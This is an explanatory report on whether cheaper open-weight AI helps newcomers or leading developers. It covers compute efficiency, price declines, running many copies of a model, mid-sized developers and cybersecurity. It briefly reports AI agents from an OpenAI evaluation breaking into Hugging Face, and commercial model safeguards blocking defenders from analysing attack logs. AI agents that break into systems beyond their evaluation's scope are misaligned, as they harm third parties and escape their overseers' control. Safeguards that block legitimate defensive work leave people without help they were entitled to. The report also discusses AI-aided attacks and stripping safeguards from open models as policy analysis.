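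Download records don't show who uses open models either. Models made by Indian organisations rose from 0.9% of downloads over the whole period to 3.4% for recent models, but those downloads could come from anywhere in the world. No African or Latin American country was among the leading producers. To protect privacy, Longpre and colleagues didn't record where individual users live, so a successful developer working alone in Nairobi would not be counted under Kenya.

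The two reports disagree less than they seem to. Hardly any universities or companies in poor countries could pay to train a competitive model, so without open weights they could build only on services that foreign companies control. This supports the Safety Report's claim about taking part in development. Özcan and colleagues find little evidence for a different claim, that open models have made people there richer or better educated. The complaints from Bangladesh about old computers and missing skills suggest that many people can't yet take advantage of open models.

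People who only want to ask questions probably save almost no money by using a hosted open model, because they can use a free version of ChatGPT or Gemini without a payment card or technical knowledge. The saving is large only in comparison with a paid plan. Someone who gets ten 1,000-token answers a day would pay about $5 a year at the cheapest host described earlier, compared with $240 for a typical subscription to a closed model. Open models offer such users more when the free services are blocked, when the internet connection is unreliable, or when a local organisation has adapted a model to their needs.

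Cheaper AI could also hurt some of the same people. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* warns that workers in low-income countries, including those in call centres and software development, may lose their jobs to automation, and argues that open models could help change this. An open model might let a call centre worker in Manila start a business, but it might also let the foreign company that hired the call centre replace the call centre sooner and at lower cost.

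## Whether cheaper AI helps newcomers or leaders more

Cheaper AI reaches the call centre worker in Manila and the foreign company that might replace the call centre at the same time. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) analysed how small and large users are affected when costs fall for everyone.

### Two effects of one improvement

Their argument starts with the money a developer spends on training. Chips turn that money into computing operations, and algorithms turn the operations into performance:

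performance = algorithms(chips(money))

Both steps become more efficient over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Such an improvement has an access effect, because more people can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, because the same money buys better performance, including for the biggest spenders.

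Suppose a newcomer has 10 units of computing power, a leader has 1,000, and a useful task takes 100. Algorithms then become ten times as efficient. The newcomer's 10 units can now do the work of 100, which is enough for the task. The leader's 1,000 units can do the work of 10,000, so the leader still has 100 times as much effective computing power as the newcomer.

Whether the newcomer's position has improved depends on whether the AI is used for a fixed task or in a contest. The table below uses two simple assumptions. On a fixed task, the chance of success is c / (c + 100), where c is the user's computing power, so a user at the threshold of 100 succeeds half the time. In a contest, each side's chance of winning is its share of the combined computing power.

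| | Newcomer does the task | Leader does the task | Newcomer beats leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 9% | 91% | 1% |
| After one tenfold gain | 50% | 99% | 1% |
| After two tenfold gains | 91% | 99.9% | 1% |

For a fixed task such as summarising a letter or sorting invoices, more computing power adds little once a model does the job well enough, so smaller users catch up. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further progress hardly matters to their users.

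Trading, lawsuits and the competition for an audience are contests, in which a slight lead can bring most of the reward. A research race is also a contest if only the first team to reach a result gets the credit or the patent. Many jobs combine contests with tasks that only need to be done well enough. The lawyer with the local model can search a client's files for every payment as well as the job requires, but may then have to argue the case against someone who uses the best model available.

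The example assumes that budgets stay the same, that everyone gets the same improvements, and that people can use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Leaders increase their lead by spending more, keeping some of their algorithms secret and, in some cases, designing their own chips. Their spending has risen quickly, from about $4.6 million to train GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023.

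Open weights have the opposite effect, because a newcomer with 10 units can download a model that took 1,000 units to train and skip the cost of training. The case for small open models relies on this exception. As Widder, Whittaker and West would point out, the exception lasts only while someone with a large budget keeps releasing models.

### How fast prices are falling

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how quickly the price of a given benchmark score falls. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages from April 2024 to October 2025. This allows for the extra tokens that reasoning models write. They then fitted this formula to the results:

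log(price) = b₀ + b₁ × log(s / (1 − s)) + b₂ × time

Here s is the model's score as a fraction, and b₂ measures how fast the price changes at a fixed score. The main estimates exclude any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. By these estimates, prices fell 5.3-fold a year on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. The researchers summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold fall a year.

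Prices can fall because of better algorithms, cheaper chips or thinner profit margins. To reduce the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models separately. Any company can host these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Their prices fell 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold on the mathematics. The researchers then removed the effect of cheaper chips, using an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year:

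4.6 × 0.7 ≈ 3.2

That leaves roughly a threefold fall each year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Here the term covers everything except margins and chips, including better training data.

The threefold figure is uncertain. For open models on the science questions, the 90% confidence interval before adjusting for chips runs from 2.2 to 9.6. When the researchers included all open models instead of only the best value, the yearly fall was 1.2-fold, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.4, which is consistent with no fall. They suggest that developers often aim for things other than value, such as speed. The threefold figure therefore describes what buyers could get by choosing the best-value models. The data also end before the steep rise in memory prices in 2026, so cheaper chips may have contributed less since then, or nothing.

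Models scoring in the top range on GPQA Diamond became 31 times cheaper each year, while those in the lowest range became only 1.7 times cheaper. Meanwhile, the cost of running a benchmark on new models stayed flat or rose, because the better models were larger and reasoned for longer. Newcomers who can wait can therefore get last year's best capability for a small fraction of its original price, but falling prices don't save money for anyone who always needs the best model.

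Byrnes (2026) proposes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation explains most of the threefold fall. As the largest models improve, developers distil them into better small ones, which then reach scores that used to require a large model. He describes himself as far from an expert, but his proposal fits the results that DeepSeek and Alibaba got from distillation. If he is right, the effect on access depends on the leaders, because prices for a given score would fall more slowly if the largest models stopped improving.

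Byrnes also compares the cost of training a model of GPT-2's quality seven years apart. OpenAI spent about $43,000 in 2019, and Karpathy's nanochat now matches GPT-2 for $73, about 600 times less. Almost anyone can afford that, although few people now have a use for such a model. Byrnes suggests that the reduction is roughly 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from more efficient code and 8-fold from better data.

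### More copies of the same model

Pilz and colleagues mostly discuss training, but computing power also matters once a model is finished. Two owners of the same weights can get different results if one runs a single copy and the other runs thousands. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

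A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and is almost certain to in 1,000, if its attempts are independent. This helps only if the owner can easily tell which attempt worked, as with a formal proof or a program that a computer can test. Attempts by the same model also tend to share mistakes, which makes the real gain smaller. If the model can't solve the problem at all, more attempts don't help. But copies of a model can also divide up a job and build on each other's results, which this calculation leaves out.

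OpenAI did this on a large scale in September 2026. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, settling a question that had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI also published a version of the proof that a computer can check. The work took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). One agent would need about a century to work the same number of hours.

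ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026), a summary of a newsletter report, puts the computing cost of settling the problem in the millions of dollars. It adds that OpenAI used an unreleased model that it considers much more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore had better weights as well as more copies, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

Running a model costs money even when its weights are free. If someone rented 10,000 copies of Qwen 3.8 27B for 88 hours, each writing 64 tokens a second, they would produce about 200 billion tokens. At $1.25 to $3.20 per million, that would cost between $250,000 and $650,000, not counting input. A thousand copies for four hours would cost about $1,200 to $2,900, which a start-up or a university department could afford now and then. The leaders' advantage is therefore greatest in work that needs many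 copies for a long time.

The leaders' spending on computing is growing fast, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, it takes Anthropic a little over two hours to spend $10 million, about the cost of training a good 27-billion-parameter model. Much of the money goes into developing new models. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on running its models, according to figures from The Information that Epoch AI cites.

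Falling prices haven't reduced these bills. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that use is growing faster than costs are falling, so total spending keeps rising. Economists call this a Jevons paradox. If the cost of a given amount of work falls fivefold in a year and a leader spends four times as much, the leader gets 20 times as much work done, while a newcomer with a fixed budget gets five times as much. In the example with 10 and 1,000 units, the leader's advantage would grow from 100-fold to 400-fold.

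The leading labs don't own or use all the world's AI computing power, though. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. That leaves room for hosting companies to compete and for newcomers to rent computing power. But Epoch AI also expected Anthropic's and OpenAI's computing power to keep growing faster than the world total in 2026.

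### Developers in the middle

Free models could hurt companies that are big enough to train their own but too small to lead. A company that spends $10 million on a small model has to earn the money back from whatever its model does better than a free one, which may be very little.

Pilz and colleagues expect smaller companies to specialise under this kind of pressure. By 2023 several had built models that were weaker than GPT-4 overall but better at finance, programming or role-play. Commey (2026) adds in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a company that releases a model to undercut a rival or set a technical standard may release more than is good for society, because it gets the benefit while other people suffer any harm from misuse.

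AI Singapore switched from training its own base model to adapting free ones. This left it more money for regional languages, so the switch is hard to count as a loss. Sina Weibo and Cisco also adapted existing small models, although they might never have trained one from scratch anyway.

Other mid-sized developers, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, still train their own models. Both companies raised money on the stock market in January 2026, and Epoch AI used their financial documents to test whether followers have an easier time than leaders. A company that can learn from others' models should need fewer experiments, so it could devote more of its research computing to final training runs. MiniMax did devote a larger share to them, but Z.ai didn't, and Epoch AI considers the evidence inconclusive.

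New suppliers of small models, such as Nanbeige, have also appeared. Open models can help such developers compete by serving as teacher models or sources of training data, as Kimi K2.5 did for Thinking Machines.

These survivors don't settle the question, because there is little record of companies that gave up on training a model. Investors' willingness to fund MiniMax and Z.ai also doesn't mean that either can make a profit, and Interconnects expected younger Chinese developers to have trouble raising money. A better test would be to follow companies that were planning to train a model when a strong free one came out. For now, it seems likely that free models have led many organisations to adapt an existing model instead of training their own, but they haven't removed the middle of the industry.

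### Attackers and defenders

Criminals also benefit from wider access to AI. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC as saying that attackers combine widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and the tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker, but AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

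This is good evidence that cheap AI helps attackers, but weaker evidence about small open models, because the agency didn't separate open models from illegally resold access to closed ones, or small models from large ones. Open models do cost less to use. Commey cites estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute that a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices cover only the use of the model, and the cheapest model isn't necessarily as good at the work.

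Defenders also use AI to find weaknesses. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, says it lets people find and fix them faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand weaknesses in one month. But a fix protects only those who install it. The NCSC also warns in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. An attacker loses little when an AI agent makes a mistake, but a hospital can't let an agent experiment on the systems its patients depend on.

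An open model helped Hugging Face investigate a break-in by AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026. Commey recounts that staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. Safeguards on commercial models blocked the request because the records contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the records private. GLM-5.2 is far larger than the models that fit on a graphics card, and Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models because its business is hosting them. Still, the case shows that safeguards can block defenders when they urgently need help.

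Commey built a mathematical model to compare the gains on each side. Keeping a model closed delays only people who can't get something similar elsewhere, for example by stealing it, using a foreign model or buying access through a reseller. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is:

chance of still being without one = e^(−λt)

Here λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes, so the average wait is 1/λ years. If the model is equally useful to everyone, this chance also measures how much an open release adds to each group's expected capability after t years. With Commey's starting values and t = 1, the results are:

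| Group | λ | Average wait | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% |
| Casual attackers | Near 0 | Very long | Nearly 100% |

On these assumptions, release helps casual attackers most, then defenders, and skilled attackers least, because they would soon have found a substitute anyway. The case for release therefore depends largely on how much harm casual attackers would do. Safeguards could still deter many casual attackers, even though skilled ones can remove the safeguards.

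Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for selected defenders followed by open release in 31.3%, keeping the model closed in 18.3%, and open release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Commey chose the ranges for the assumptions for illustration rather than measuring them, so these percentages aren't probabilities. Keeping the model closed was best in 32.3% of cases with wider ranges and 7.7% with narrower ones.

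Early access also works only if defenders use it quickly. With Commey's starting values, selected defenders who get a model a year early have a 70% chance of putting protection in place before skilled attackers find a substitute. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, the chance falls to 11%.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, proposes that developers judge a release by how much risk it adds beyond what is already available. A model adds little if its abilities are available cheaply elsewhere, so models well behind the best closed ones would need lighter checks. This would put most small models in the lightest category. Z.AI makes the GLM models and has an interest in such rules, but it held back GLM-5.3's weights until selected security partners had tested the model.

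Two points in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* weaken the case for light checks. Removing a model's safeguards takes some skill, but one capable team can do it and share the result with everyone else. Small increases in risk can also add up over many releases, even if each release looks harmless compared with the one before. Filtering dangerous material out of the training text is one of the more durable defences, because a model that never learned something is harder to retrain for misuse, but a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

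Leaders' greater computing power could also protect people who don't have it. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to discover most dangerous abilities first, which gives them time to warn others and build defences before cheaper models catch up. These developers could also run many more copies of their models to look for weaknesses than an attacker could. This works less well where attack is much easier than defence, as it may be in biology. The best small models lag the leading ones by roughly 6 to 12 months. In computer security, that gives defenders some time, but a small business that installs its updates a year late gets no benefit.
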